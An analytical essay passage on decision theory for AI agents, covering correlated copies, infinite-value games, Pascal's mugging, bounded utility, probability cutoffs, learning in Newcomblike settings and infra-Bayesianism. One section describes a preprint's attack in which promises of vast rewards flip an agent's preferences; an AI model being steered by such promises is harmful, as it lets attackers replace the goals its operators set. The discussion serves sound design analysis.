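Anyone with a copy of a program can run it to see what it does, whereas predicting a person almost perfectly may be beyond any technology. Programs also resemble each other more closely than people do. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways this happens. Developers may build several AIs from the same base model, or separate systems may arrive at similar solutions to the same task.

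Meulemans and colleagues study agents that predict their own acts along with everything else. Such an agent treats its own choice as evidence about what similar agents will do, so it reasons much as EDT prescribes and cooperates with an exact copy of itself. They also prove that if the agent starts out favouring simple hypotheses about the world, it will always expect some correlation between its own policy and its surroundings, because a world full of similar agents takes less information to describe. For such an agent, the conditions under which CDT and EDT agree never hold exactly, and the only question is how large the correlation is. These results don't show whether today's language models behave this way, but experiments in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) suggest that signals of similarity can make them cooperate.

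Suppose a company runs 1,000 copies of an agent on a shared server. A copy that uses the server heavily gains 1 but slows the server down, which lowers every copy's payoff by 0.01, including its own. A copy that follows CDT therefore expects a net gain of 0.99 from heavy use, whatever the others do. If every copy follows CDT, each ends up with 1 − 10 = −9, and the company loses 9,000 in total. A copy that follows EDT will avoid heavy use, even if the copies don't match exactly, as long as its own heavy use is evidence that raises the probability of heavy use by each other copy by more than about 10 percentage points.

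The company's own code caused the 9,000, so the company can count it as a loss without taking a side on Newcomb's problem. It also has an easier remedy than a new decision theory, the one Schwarz proposed for the prisoners. If each copy cares about the company's total, it will weigh a gain of 1 against a loss of 10, so a causal agent will leave the server alone.

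## Expected utility when stakes are very large and probabilities very small

Causal, evidential and functional decision theory all maximise expected utility. When utility has no upper limit, summing probability-weighted utilities can itself go wrong, even in problems without predictors or copies. All three theories share this failure, so switching between them doesn't help. Martin Smith notes in *Decision Theory and De Minimis Risk* that the dispute between causal and evidential theorists makes no difference to his examples.

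### A game with infinite value

Nicolaus Bernoulli described the first version of the St Petersburg game in 1713. In the modern version, someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. The player wins $2 if this happens on the first toss, $4 if it happens on the second, and 2ⁿ dollars if it happens on the nth. The expected winnings are

½ · 2 + ¼ · 4 + ⅛ · 8 + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + … = ∞

An agent that maximises expected money should therefore pay any price to play, although three times in four it will win $4 or less.

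A limit on the prize removes the absurdity. Suppose the bank can pay at most 2³⁰ dollars, about $1.07 billion, and pays this if the first 29 tosses are all tails. Each of those 29 tosses still adds $1 to the game's expected value. The top prize has a probability of 1/2²⁹, so it adds $2, for a total of $31. The exact limit hardly matters, since multiplying it by 1,024 would add only $10.

In 1728 Gabriel Cramér argued that money has limited value to the player, because a sensible man has no more use for twenty million coins than for ten million. He also showed that the game can have a finite value even if utility never stops growing. If utility grows as the square root of money, his version of the game, which starts with a prize of one coin, is worth the same as 2.9 coins for certain. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox* explains that as long as utility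 has no ceiling, someone can raise the prizes until they are worth 2, 4, 8 and so on in utility, which makes the expected utility infinite again.

Richard Jeffrey objected that anyone who offers the game is lying about the size of their bank. He is surely right, but an agent that gives the offer any chance of being genuine still assigns it infinite expected utility, because infinity multiplied by a tiny probability is infinity. Every act that might lead to such a game then has the same infinite value, so the agent can't rank them.

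The infinite value also makes the player's behaviour odd after the game. Whatever she has won is finite, so she would give it back and pay a fee to play again, and she would do the same after every later game.

### A game with no value at all

In *Vexing expectations*, Nover and Hájek introduced the Pasadena game, in which rewards alternate with penalties. If the first heads comes on toss n, the player wins 2ⁿ/n units of utility when n is odd and loses 2ⁿ/n when n is even. Adding the terms in the order of the tosses gives

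1 − ½ + ⅓ − ¼ + … = ln 2 ≈ 0.69

Taking two penalties after each reward gives a different answer:

1 − ½ − ¼ + ⅓ − ⅙ − ⅛ + … = ½ ln 2 ≈ 0.35

Both sums contain the same terms. The rewards add up to infinity and so do the penalties, so someone can make the total come to any number by choosing which to add next. Nothing in the rules favours one order over another. The player could write the payoffs on cards, drop them and pick them up in a new order without changing the game.

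A limit helps here too. If the bank ends the game after 30 tails, only 30 terms remain, and they add up to 0.68 in any order. But the choice of limit matters more than in the St Petersburg game. If the bank stops collecting penalties after toss 30 but keeps paying rewards up to toss 60, the game is worth 1.02.

Some theorists would rather extend expected utility to such games than impose a limit. Easwaran, in *Strong and weak expectations*, values a game by its average payoff over many plays. If a player decides in advance to play a large enough number of Pasadena games, her average payoff is almost certain to be close to ln 2, so Easwaran takes ln 2 as the fair price of one game. This method doesn't work for Paul Bartha's Arroyo game, which has the same series as the Pasadena game but no such average. Alexander (2011), in *Expectations and choiceworthiness*, uses a modified Pasadena game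 to argue that the long-run average can be a very poor measure of what a single play is worth.

Mark Colyvan's rule compares two options state by state. Option a is better than option b if

Σ P(s) · (U(a, s) − U(b, s)) > 0

The Altadena game pays one unit more than the Pasadena game however the coin lands, so the rule ranks it higher by exactly 1, although neither game has an expected utility. But the rule fails to compare two games if one offers a free St Petersburg game as a bonus for heads on the second toss and the other offers it for heads on the third. The first is clearly better, yet the sum of the weighted differences contains infinity minus infinity. The rule also can't settle whether to play the Pasadena game at a fixed price, since subtracting a constant from every payoff leaves the total dependent on the order in which the terms are added. Colyvan considers this question about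 price ill-posed, but *Perplexing expectations* (2006) disagrees.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), Colyvan's rule agrees with ordinary expected utility when there are finitely many states, and Easwaran's agrees with it whenever an ordinary expected utility exists. So neither rule helps when every number is finite and expected utility still gives advice that looks terrible.

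### Pascal's mugging

*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) describes such a case, which Eliezer Yudkowsky had named two years earlier. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal for his wallet, whose contents Pascal values at one happy day. In return, the mugger promises to use magical powers he claims to have to give Pascal 1,000 quadrillion extra happy days. Pascal thinks the chance that the mugger will deliver is one in 10 quadrillion. The promise is therefore worth 100 happy days in expectation, so Pascal hands over his wallet.

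Gains and losses wouldn't average out over many choices here, so a common defence of expected utility doesn't apply. If Pascal paid a billion such muggers, each with an independent chance of being genuine, the probability that even one would deliver would be one in ten million. In Kosonen's (2022) *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, Satan offers every fifty years to toss a coin that will bring paradise if it lands heads and fifty years of torture for everyone on Earth if it lands tails. The chance of ever seeing heads is extremely small, but the paradise is so vast that accepting always has the higher expected utility. People who maximise expected utility therefore accept every time, and almost certainly suffer until the planet becomes uninhabitable.

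A policy of refusing to pay discourages muggers who can predict it, but an updateless agent will still pay if the promised reward is large enough and it gives any credence to there being a real magician who rewards only those who pay. The expected reward then outweighs all the money that refusing would save.

Perhaps Pascal assigns too high a probability to the mugger's larger promises. Early in the conversation, he says that the mugger is much less likely to bring him 20,000 livres than 100. If the chance of delivery falls faster than the promise grows, bigger promises have lower expected value. Robin Hanson proposed penalizing the probability in roughly this way. Wikipedia's *Pascal's mugging* reports Yudkowsky's objection that the penalty might count against a hypothesis even when it is probable enough to deserve attention.

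In *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*, Hiller and Hasan (2023) offer a "many muggers" response, modelled on the objection to Pascal's Wager that there are many possible gods and some might reward unbelief. Similarly, keeping the wallet might bring some vast reward that nobody has mentioned. Both replies leave expected utility intact. A designer who relies on them has to make sure her agent assigns probabilities this way for every story a stranger might tell it.

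### Bounding utility

Another approach is to give the agent a utility function that is bounded above and below. *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) shows why this has a drawback. In its example, a dying man has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to trade it for ten years with probability 0.999, then a hundred with probability 0.999², and so on. Each trade multiplies the expected number of years by 9.99, and each looks worth taking. After 50,000 trades, the man has less than one chance in 10²¹ of surviving the night.

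Anyone who wants to avoid that ending must either refuse some tiny extra risk, however large the payoff, or deny that "better than" is transitive. Beckstead and Thomas call the first policy timid and the policy of accepting every such trade reckless. An agent that maximises expected utility is timid if its utility has a ceiling and reckless if it doesn't.

Bounding utility above and below gives the St Petersburg and Pasadena games finite expected utilities, but it protects an agent from Pascal's mugging only if the bounds are tight enough. If the upper bound is B times the value of the agent's wallet, and the agent believes the mugger with probability p, the agent is sure to keep the wallet only when pB is less than 1. In Bostrom's example, p is 1 in 10 quadrillion, so B must be below 10 quadrillion.

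A floor on utility is less effective against Martin Smith's mugger, who threatens a nuclear war that would kill billions. Suppose the agent thinks there is a one-in-a-billion chance that he is telling the truth. If the floor is set at the loss of all eight billion people alive, the expected loss from refusing is still eight lives, so the agent pays. A floor high enough to prevent this would also make the agent treat a billion deaths as hardly worse than a much smaller disaster.

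Agents near the ceiling behave strangely too. Beckstead and Thomas compare two bets on a fair coin. The first gives ten billion happy years on heads and an hour of misery on tails. The second gives 10⁸⁰ happy years on heads and an hour and one second of misery on tails. An agent that is almost at its ceiling after ten billion years picks the first bet to avoid the extra second of misery.

A ceiling on utility can make an agent more interested in long shots. Suppose the agent's utility depends on how well the whole of history has gone, and it is almost certain that history has gone superbly. Helping everyone alive would then raise its utility by only 0.000001. But there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that historians have hidden a terrible past, in which case helping just a few people would raise its utility by 0.01. Helping those few has ten times the expected utility, so the agent acts on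 the unlikely possibility.

### Ignoring small probabilities

In 1777 the naturalist Buffon proposed that people could disregard any probability of about one in 10,000 or less. Mortality tables gave a healthy man of 56 roughly that chance of dying in the next 24 hours, and such a man doesn't worry about it. With this cutoff, a St Petersburg player counts only the first 13 tosses and values the game at $13. This cutoff is much too high as a general rule. Lewis (2023) points out in *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* that people routinely prevent or insure against risks of one in a million.

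In Martin Smith's formal version of the rule, the agent takes each act, deletes every outcome with a probability below a threshold t, scales up the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1, and calculates expected utility as usual.

| Rule | St Petersburg game | Pasadena game | Pascal's mugger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unbounded expected utility | infinite | undefined | pay |
| Easwaran's long-run average | infinite | ln 2 | pay |
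| Colyvan's comparison | better than any fixed sum | ranks it below Altadena, but can't price it | pay |
| Bounded utility | finite | finite | refuse if the bound is tight enough |
| Probability threshold | finite | finite | refuse if his story is less likely than t |

The threshold has a serious flaw when risks accumulate. Suppose an agent runs a factory and considers 1,000 safeguards, one after another. Each costs $100 and removes an independent one-in-a-million risk of a $1 billion accident. Each safeguard is worth $1,000 in expectation, so an ordinary maximiser buys them all. An agent with a threshold of one in 100,000 treats every risk as zero and buys none. It saves $100,000 but accepts expected accident losses of $1 million, with a chance of about one in a thousand (1 − 0.999999¹⁰⁰⁰) of at least one accident.

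If the agent treated all the safeguards as a single decision and listed "at least one accident" as an outcome, the probability of that outcome would be a hundred times the threshold, and the agent would buy them. Its choice therefore depends on how somebody listed the outcomes. Any risk can be divided in the same way into outcomes that fall below the threshold. *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities* observes that the chance of a catastrophic pandemic between one and two o'clock on a given afternoon in 2055 may be tiny, as it may be for every other hour, and that ignoring a high total risk for this reason "would be mad". A shuffled pack of cards is an extreme case, since every possible order has a probability of about one in 8 × 10⁶⁷ and a strict cutoff would ignore them all.

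The philosopher Nicholas Smith, who defends a modern version of Buffon's idea, replies that the threshold can differ from one decision to the next. That is reasonable, but a programmer has to specify how. She could limit the total probability of everything the agent ignores and divide that limit among its decisions. If the agent makes a million decisions and ignores one outcome in each, keeping the total below one in a million requires a threshold of one in a trillion. The agent would then hand over the wallet again to the man threatening nuclear war, because the probability of his threat, one in a billion, is above that threshold.

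Beckstead and Thomas have the agent ignore the extreme ends of the range of outcomes, except to break ties. Whether "a payoff this good or better" falls below the threshold then doesn't depend on how finely the payoffs are described. But small risks can still accumulate across separate decisions, and the agent's choices can change abruptly at the threshold. With a threshold of 0.00001 and unbounded utility, an agent still gives up any certain good for a 0.000011 chance of a sufficiently enormous payoff, so a mugger whose promise falls just below the threshold can succeed by making it slightly more believable.

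Thresholds also let other people take money from the agent. Say it ignores probabilities below one in a million, and it has a 1% chance of receiving a ticket that wins $10 billion one time in 100,000. Its overall chance of the prize is one in ten million, which it ignores, so it will pay a few dollars to replace the ticket with $1,000 in cash. If the 1% chance comes up, the ticket's chance of winning is above the threshold, so the agent now values the ticket at $100,000 and pays again to swap back. It has then paid twice to end up where it began. If the 1% chance doesn't come up, it has paid once for nothing. An agent that foresaw its change of mind could refuse the first trade. Kosonen considers several ways to avoid such traps, including sticking to a plan made in advance, but still thinks they present "a difficult challenge" to anyone who discounts small probabilities.

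### A cutoff borrowed from physics

A 2025 post, *Effective Decision Theory*, proposes that an agent should treat outcomes below a probability cutoff as impossible, just as an effective theory in physics leaves out very heavy particles at low energies. The cutoff would vary with the context, the stakes and the quality of the data, and the theory would aim to be coherent only within its domain.

Effective theories are trustworthy because physicists calculate the size of what they discard and find that it is small. The comparison leaves out this step. An outcome's contribution to expected utility is its probability times its utility, so the contribution can be large even when the probability is low. In the St Petersburg game, every toss contributes $1 to the expected payoff however unlikely the agent is to reach it, and the contributions from tosses beyond any cutoff add up to infinity. The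 post's justification is that estimates of extremely low probabilities are unreliable, which is true, but an unreliable estimate may be too low.

Someone could supply the missing calculation for an agent with bounded utility. If the agent discards outcomes with a total probability of η(a) for act a, and rescales the rest, no event's probability changes by more than η(a). By the same reasoning as in the earlier error bound, its choice between a and b then costs at most

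(η(a) + η(b)) · R

where R is again the gap in utility between the best and worst outcomes. For each of the factory's safeguards, this gives $1,000, and the true loss is $900. With a limit on R and on the number of decisions, a designer could choose a cutoff whose total cost she knows in advance.

But a cutoff chosen this way can't serve the post's purpose. An effective theory gives nearly the same answers as the fuller theory behind it, whereas this cutoff is meant to give a different answer from expected utility when a mugger appears. The cutoff must fall as the stakes rise to keep the error small, so a mugger can bring his offer back above it by promising more. The bound on utility therefore has to stop the mugger, and the cutoff can only reduce the agent's computation. The post lists the choice of threshold and formal coherence as open questions.

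### Robbing an agent with promises

Razdan, in *Bounding the Long Tail*, a recent preprint, treats the mugging as a security hole in AI agents. Suppose an agent dislikes doing X, which leads to an outcome with negative utility U(O). An attacker promises a reward R* for doing X, and the agent believes him with probability p. Then

EU(X) = p · U(R*) + U(O)

The attacker can make this positive by promising enough, and he never has to keep the promise. Razdan adds that the attacker could reverse any of the agent's preferences this way, in effect replacing its goals with his own.

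The algebra is correct, but it assumes that utility has no upper bound and that p does not fall too quickly as the promise grows. If p is inversely proportional to the square of U(R*), for example, doubling the promised utility halves the promise's expected value. Razdan's preprint shows that one kind of agent would be easy to rob, but it reports no experiments, leaves simulations to future work, and does not show that anyone has built such an agent.

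Razdan rejects bounded utility as a requirement of rationality, partly because it changes what the agent wants to fit the theory. This is a fair complaint about a theory of human rationality, but it matters less to a designer, who has to write or train the agent's goals anyway. Razdan prefers that the agent ignore probabilities below some threshold, which should be no lower than the probability that the agent's reasoning has failed completely, perhaps one in ten billion. Razdan argues that a malfunction is always a better explanation for evidence of anything less likely than this.

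That is wrong as a general claim. Suppose an agent reads a random 12-digit number off a screen. Each number had a prior probability of one in a trillion, far below the threshold, yet the agent is right to believe what it reads. A malfunction could have produced any number, so it was very unlikely to produce that one. The argument works better against muggers, because a skilled fraud would behave much like a real magician.

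Razdan also suggests that a committee of independent agents could safely consider smaller probabilities, because a majority is unlikely to fail at once. Copies of one model wouldn't count as independent, since they are liable to share the same faults. One objection is that a threshold might make an agent ignore a grave risk such as a nuclear meltdown. Razdan answers that most catastrophic risks are far more likely than one in ten billion and that separate safety analyses can handle the rest. That is sensible for a power station with a team of engineers, but the agent itself would still ignore any risk below the threshold.

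An agent that ignores probabilities below one in ten billion would be protected from Bostrom's mugger but not from Martin Smith's, whose story has a one-in-a-billion chance of being true. Razdan recommends a bound on utility as an optional extra protection. Without that bound, anyone who can convince the agent that his story has a one-in-a-billion chance of being true can still get whatever he asks for.

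## When the decision rule is learned instead of written

The error bounds so far assume that somebody knows which rule the agent follows. But most AI systems today learn how to choose through training that rewards some kinds of behaviour, and the resulting rule may not match any theory that philosophers have named. Designers need to know what rule the training will produce, and how well it will do when people or programs respond to the agent's habits as well as its acts.

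### When the world responds to a policy

*Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors et al., 2021) uses self-driving cars to illustrate the problem. Suppose a company compares careful and aggressive driving by having a car pick one at random each day. Other drivers don't know which style the car is using, so they treat it the same every day, and careful driving probably does better. The company then puts thousands of careful cars on the road. Drivers learn that these cars rarely take risks and start cutting in front of them, so journeys take much longer and some of the safety benefit disappears. The company's test missed this effect because drivers had no way to know in advance that the test car would drive carefully.

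Researchers usually model a learning agent's surroundings as a Markov decision process, a set of states with rules that give the probability of each reward and each next state after the agent acts. In what Bell and colleagues call a Newcomblike decision process, those probabilities can also depend directly on the agent's policy, which is the probability that it takes each act in each state.

Value-based learners are a common type of reinforcement learning agent. They keep a running estimate of the reward that follows each act and mostly take the act with the highest estimate. An ε-greedy agent tries something else a small fraction ε of the time. A softmax agent gives every act some probability, with more for acts that have higher estimates, and a setting called the temperature controls how strongly it favours the best. Both usually experiment less over time.

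In their version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor knows the agent's policy but not which act the agent will pick. If the agent takes one box with probability p, the opaque box is full with probability p. One-boxing then earns 10p on average, and two-boxing earns 5 + 10p. In the agent's records, two-boxing averages 5 more than one-boxing whatever the value of p, so the agent takes two boxes more often and finds the opaque box full less often. It ends up earning 5 a round, while an agent that always took one box would earn 10.

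Bell and colleagues prove a general version of this. If a value-based learner settles on a policy and its estimates become accurate for that policy, the policy is ratifiable, meaning that no other act would earn more than the acts the agent takes, given that it follows the policy. If another act did earn more, the agent would eventually discover this through its experiments and change its policy. They also prove that a ratifiable policy always exists if rewards and transitions vary continuously with the policy. They think this continuity is often realistic, because even someone with the agent's source code may have to estimate its probabilities by running it many times.

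A ratifiable policy can still be bad. Suppose an agent plays a game against an opponent who picks from the same policy. Each player chooses A or B, and the agent gets 2 if both choose A, 1 if both choose B and 0 if they differ. Always choosing B is ratifiable, because an agent that tried A alone would get nothing. A learner that starts out mostly choosing B can therefore get stuck choosing B and getting 1 when it could have had 2.

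For problems with a single state, a designer can turn the theorem into an error bound. Let D be the largest change in any one act's expected reward that a change of policy can cause. Suppose the learner has settled on a ratifiable policy π, and let π* be the best policy. Under π*, each act earns at most D more than it would under π, and under π no act earns more than the learner is already getting. Therefore

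loss ≤ D

In the Newcomb example, D is 10 and the loss is 5. In the game with A and B, D is 2 and the loss is 1. When nobody responds to the policy, D is zero and the learner loses nothing. The car company could estimate D by running a fleet known to be careful in one city and a fleet known to be aggressive in another, and comparing how the same manoeuvre turns out in each. But the bound applies only if the learner settles on a policy, which it may never do.

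### Death in Damascus as a learning problem

Death in Damascus, where Death predicts which city a traveller will choose, shows how a learner can fail to settle on a policy. Bell and colleagues give the agent 10 if it survives and 0 if it dies. Death knows the agent's probabilities but can't foresee the result of a coin toss. An agent that always goes to the same city always dies, while one that chooses by tossing a fair coin survives half the time and averages 5. Tossing a fair coin is both the best policy and the only ratifiable one.

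An ε-greedy agent can't learn this policy, because it is always more likely to choose one city than the other. While it favours Damascus, Death usually goes there too, and the agent usually survives its rare trips to Aleppo. It therefore switches to favouring Aleppo, and Death follows. If it tries the less favoured city 1% of the time, it averages about 0.2 a round. It may visit each city equally often over a long period, so an observer who only counted its trips could mistake it for an agent using the best policy.

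Softmax agents can do better. In a second version of the problem, dying in Aleppo is worth 5, and the best policy, again the only ratifiable one, is to go there two times in three. Bell and colleagues ran at least 20,000 simulations at each of many cooling speeds, and the agents reliably learned this policy when the temperature fell slowly enough.

Slow cooling doesn't always work. Bell and colleagues construct a problem with three acts in which the only ratifiable policy is to mix them equally, but a softmax agent that gets close to this mixture tends to move away again. They prove that, under stated conditions, such an agent almost surely never settles. They suspect the same happens in a simpler game, rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who copies the agent's probabilities, where a win scores 1 and a loss scores −10. In their simulations, ε-greedy agents kept switching from one favourite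 act to another, at longer and longer intervals. A designer who tested such an agent between switches could easily think it had finished learning.

### What exactly the predictor foresees

Vanessa Kosoy's comment on Finnveden (2019), *Formalising decision theory is hard*, seems to contradict these results. She argued that any reinforcement learning algorithm that faces Newcomb's problem repeatedly will learn to take one box, because doing so gets it the money.

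Kosoy's predictor foresees the act itself, including the result of any coin toss. The agent therefore finds the opaque box full whenever it takes one box and empty whenever it takes both. With Bell and colleagues' payoffs, it gets 10 for one-boxing and 5 for two-boxing. If the predictor instead knows only the agent's probabilities, an agent that one-boxes 90% of the time finds the opaque box full 90% of the time whichever act it takes. It then averages 9 for one-boxing and 14 for two-boxing. Bell and colleagues consider this second predictor more realistic for AI, since a program can produce numbers that look random to everyone else while its source code reveals the probabilities. Kosoy agrees that this version is harder, because the agent can't easily discover from experience what the predictor responds to.

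The same learner may therefore take one box or two, depending on the predictor, which makes it hard to say which decision theory it follows. Kosoy says reinforcement learning looks causal, because the agent's model of the world includes no causes of its own acts. Finnveden replies that learners without a model of the world end up, in most or all situations, with the policy that evidential decision theory (EDT) recommends. Even EDT recommends taking two boxes against the second predictor if the agent knows its own probabilities, much as in the tickle defence.

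Kosoy objects more broadly that philosophers give the agent a causal diagram and ask only what it should do next. A real agent has to learn its model of the world, so she thinks a type of model is meaningful only together with a method for learning it. Someone who describes a reliable predictor should also explain how the agent learned that the predictor is reliable.

### Planning for the worst case

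In 2020, Kosoy and Alexander Appel presented their alternative, infra-Bayesianism, in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*. An ordinary Bayesian agent spreads its belief over a set of complete descriptions of the world, and the usual guarantees that it will learn to do well require one of them to be true. But the world contains the agent and other things at least as complicated, so no description the agent can hold will be exactly right.

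An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can leave questions open. It is a set of probability distributions, with no opinion about which of them applies. The agent judges each policy by its worst expected result in the set and picks the policy whose worst result is best:

choose π to maximise min E_μ[U | π], where μ ranges over the set

Suppose a gambling machine has two levers. The first pays 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and the second pays 1 with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. Somebody may be changing both probabilities every round. The agent compares the worst cases, 0.3 and 0.4, and pulls the second lever. It keeps doing so however often the first lever has paid, because whoever controls the machine could be luring it.

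In his conversation with Kosoy under Finnveden's post, Abram Demski of MIRI asked how this would solve XOR blackmail, the case of the termites and the honest letter-writer. Suppose the case repeats every year, with a 1% chance of termites that cost $1,000,000. One of the agent's hypotheses is that this chance stays at 1% regardless of whether a letter comes or the agent pays. The hypothesis doesn't predict when letters will come, but it guarantees that an agent that refuses to pay will lose no more than $10,000 a year on average. A rival hypothesis is that paying prevents termites. The agent's observations will never refute it, since the house has no termites whenever the agent pays. But the rival guarantees very little, because in its worst case the house has termites and no letter comes, so the agent has no chance to pay. The agent learns to do at least as well as the best guarantee that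 any of its true hypotheses gives. Always paying wouldn't meet that standard, because it would lose $10,990 a year on average, more than the $10,000 limit under the first hypothesis.

The method needs an extra device to handle Newcomb's problem. The agent imagines an opponent who chooses the prediction and wants to hurt the agent. If the agent's action doesn't match the prediction, the model treats that outcome as impossible and counts it as the best possible result, so the opponent never chooses a false prediction. One-boxing then guarantees at least $1,000,000, compared with $1,000 for two-boxing, so the agent takes one box.

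### Which problems qualify

In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Kosoy said that infra-Bayesianism "basically solves all the paradoxes", including Newcomb's problem and counterfactual mugging. In counterfactual mugging, a perfect predictor tosses a coin and asks the agent for $100 if it lands heads. If it lands tails, the predictor gives the agent $10,000, but only if he predicts that the agent would have paid on heads. An agent with a policy of paying gains $4,950 on average, but once the coin has landed heads, both causal and evidential decision theory recommend keeping the $100.

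The method doesn't solve quite every paradox. Brittany Gelb's introduction, *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, explains that a problem must meet a condition called pseudocausality. A problem meets it if there is a best policy π* such that an agent following any worse policy has some chance of actually doing something π* forbids.

| Problem | Best policy | What happens to an agent with a worse policy | Meets the condition? |
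|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | take one box | it takes two | yes |
| XOR blackmail | refuse | it gets a letter and pays | yes |
| Counterfactual mugging | pay | on heads, it refuses | yes |
| Both boxes transparent, second box full only if the agent would leave the $1,000 on seeing it full | leave the $1,000 | it never sees a full box | no |
| The same, with a predictor who sometimes fills the box by mistake | leave the $1,000 | it occasionally sees a full box and takes both | yes |

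In the fourth case, an agent that would take both boxes always finds the second one empty. It never acts on its bad policy, so nothing that happens to it distinguishes that policy from the best one. By the same definition, Parfit's hitchhiker fails the condition if the driver never misjudges anyone, because a hitchhiker who wouldn't pay is left in the desert and never reaches the town where she would have kept the money. The problem meets the condition if the driver is right only 70% of the time.

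By the theorem, if a problem meets the condition, a policy that is best in the agent's worst-case model is also best in the actual problem. This holds in the limit where the agent faces the problem repeatedly and cares about distant rounds almost as much as the next one. The agent's hypotheses must also include a suitable model.

This is one of the closest things decision theory has to a domain of validity for a whole agent. A designer can check the condition by listing the policies and what could happen under each, without first asking whether the theory gives the right answer. But she can't work out from the condition alone how quickly the agent will learn. A more accurate predictor makes the best policy harder to learn. If the predictor in the last row of the table errs once in 1,000 rounds, the agent's model shows almost no advantage to leaving the $1,000 until the agent has played hundreds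 of rounds.

### Problems that an agent meets only once

Kosoy was less confident about counterfactual mugging in 2019. She doubted that an agent could learn from experience how the predictor responds to what the agent would have done if the coin had landed the other way. She suggested letting the agent make binding commitments that the predictor can see, so that the agent could test how the predictor responds to them. Demski worried that the agent would permanently bind itself to foolish commitments before it knew much about the world. Kosoy answered that the commitments would have to expire. She also wasn't sure that a sophisticated agent should have to solve this problem, because the problem might not be fair.

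They disagreed more sharply about a predictor who thinks much more slowly than the agent. Suppose the predictor learns from the agent's past choices, and the agent cares far more about this round than about later ones. The agent takes both boxes every time, though it would like the predictor to expect it to take one. Kosoy thought two-boxing was right for such an agent, since it prefers a gain now to larger gains later. Demski didn't think impatience was the main problem, because a predictable one-boxer does better even in the first round if the predictor can study its source code beforehand. The same is true for an agent facing the last Newcomb-like problem of its life.

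Kosoy asked again how the agent could know that the predictor would be right the first time. She joked that someone could write a one-line "predictor" that always defects, with a comment saying it defects only because it knows the other player will. An agent has no reason to care what a sufficiently weak predictor predicts. But she accepted part of Demski's idea and suggested how an agent might learn it. The agent could discover that the predictor cooperates whenever the agent both cooperates and avoids long calculations. The agent would then keep its thinking simple enough for the predictor to follow.

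A designer can't easily set aside Demski's concern about single cases, because the learning theorems are about what an agent does after many rounds, and she may be most worried about a decision it will make only once. Kosoy also noted that an agent can ruin itself while it is learning if its environment contains a trap, meaning a mistake it can't undo. Kosoy regards this as a separate problem, but it can be just as dangerous.

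### How fast, and at what price

In *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, Appel and Kosoy (2025) calculate how quickly a worst-case planner can learn. Their agent has a class of models, each of which leaves some things for an opponent to decide. A household robot, for example, might have precise probabilities for how objects move but only a range of possibilities for what people will do. Regret is the total reward over all rounds that the best policy would guarantee under a true model, minus the total the agent receives.

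For an environment with S states and A acts, where the agent plays T episodes of H steps each, they prove that regret grows no faster than about

H · √(S³AT)

Dividing the bound by the number of steps, HT, limits the average shortfall per step to about √(S³A/T), ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. This limit shrinks as the number of episodes, T, grows. With ten states, five acts and at most 1 to gain per step, it falls below 0.01 after about 50 million episodes. The agent may learn much faster than that, but a designer can't count on it. Appel and Kosoy say that their algorithm isn't computationally efficient, and they don't know whether a fast one could match its bound.

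The guarantee also applies in worlds that aren't hostile. If a more optimistic model is also true, the agent's average reward will eventually be at least about as high as that model guarantees.

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) presents the first working agent of this kind. The paper tests the agent on Newcomb's problem with prizes of 1 and 10 and a predictor who knows the agent's probabilities. With these prizes, one-boxing earns more on average when the predictor's accuracy is above 55%, by the condition given earlier (2p − 1 > x/z). The agent correctly switched to one-boxing at that accuracy.

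The programmers gave the agent the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so it had nothing to learn, which makes the result less impressive than it sounds. It beat Bell and colleagues' learners because it evaluated whole policies. Its worst-case planning made no difference, since any agent that evaluated whole policies with the same information would have done as well.

The experiment with traps is more informative. One of two levers gives a reward 70% of the time and the other 30%, but in a risky world the better lever occasionally gives a penalty of 1,000. When 99% of worlds were risky, a Bayesian agent that began 99% sure its world was safe had a catastrophe rate of 65% and a median regret of about 610. The infra-Bayesian agent had a catastrophe rate of 4% and a median regret of 9.6, the same as a Bayesian agent that knew the true odds. When 99% of worlds were safe, the infra-Bayesian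 agent's median regret was 39.6, compared with 0.4 for a Bayesian agent that knew this.

Worst-case planning therefore protects the agent from danger, but makes it give up a lot when the world is safe. Someone still has to decide which dangers the agent should plan for. If they leave one out, the guarantee doesn't cover it, and if they include every danger they can imagine, the agent may pass up nearly everything worth doing. Aryal and colleagues also point out that their agent handles only small problems with a few possible outcomes.

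### What language models choose

Nobody writes a decision rule for a language model to apply, so people have asked the models which one they favour. In June 2025, *Every Major LLM Endorses Newcomb One-Boxing* reported that leading chatbots, asked whether they would take one box or two, all chose one. Readers of the LessWrong version noted that the test used a single answer from each model, and one had seen DeepSeek R1 answer another philosophical question both ways. Another said that very few people on the site endorse two-boxing, so the models may be repeating a common opinion from their training text.

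A follow-up in early 2026, *Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder*, tested seven newer models, including Claude Opus 4.5, ChatGPT 5.2 and Gemini 3. ("Thirder" refers to an answer to the Sleeping Beauty probability puzzle.) All seven took one box, and all seven chose to smoke in the smoking lesion problem. Functional decision theory (FDT) gives both answers, but neither causal decision theory (CDT) nor a simple version of EDT does. A model that had memorised the popular answer to each puzzle and followed no theory would also give both.

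DTBench, a test from the AI safety group Redwood Research, helps separate understanding of decision theory from opinions about it. Epoch AI describes it as 537 multiple-choice questions, most of them original questions by Caspar Oesterheld. Of these, 407 have correct answers, and the other 130 ask about attitudes, such as whether to one-box. Models that do better on the questions with correct answers also tend to favour EDT over CDT. This is weak evidence for EDT, since both tendencies could come from training on more of the same literature.

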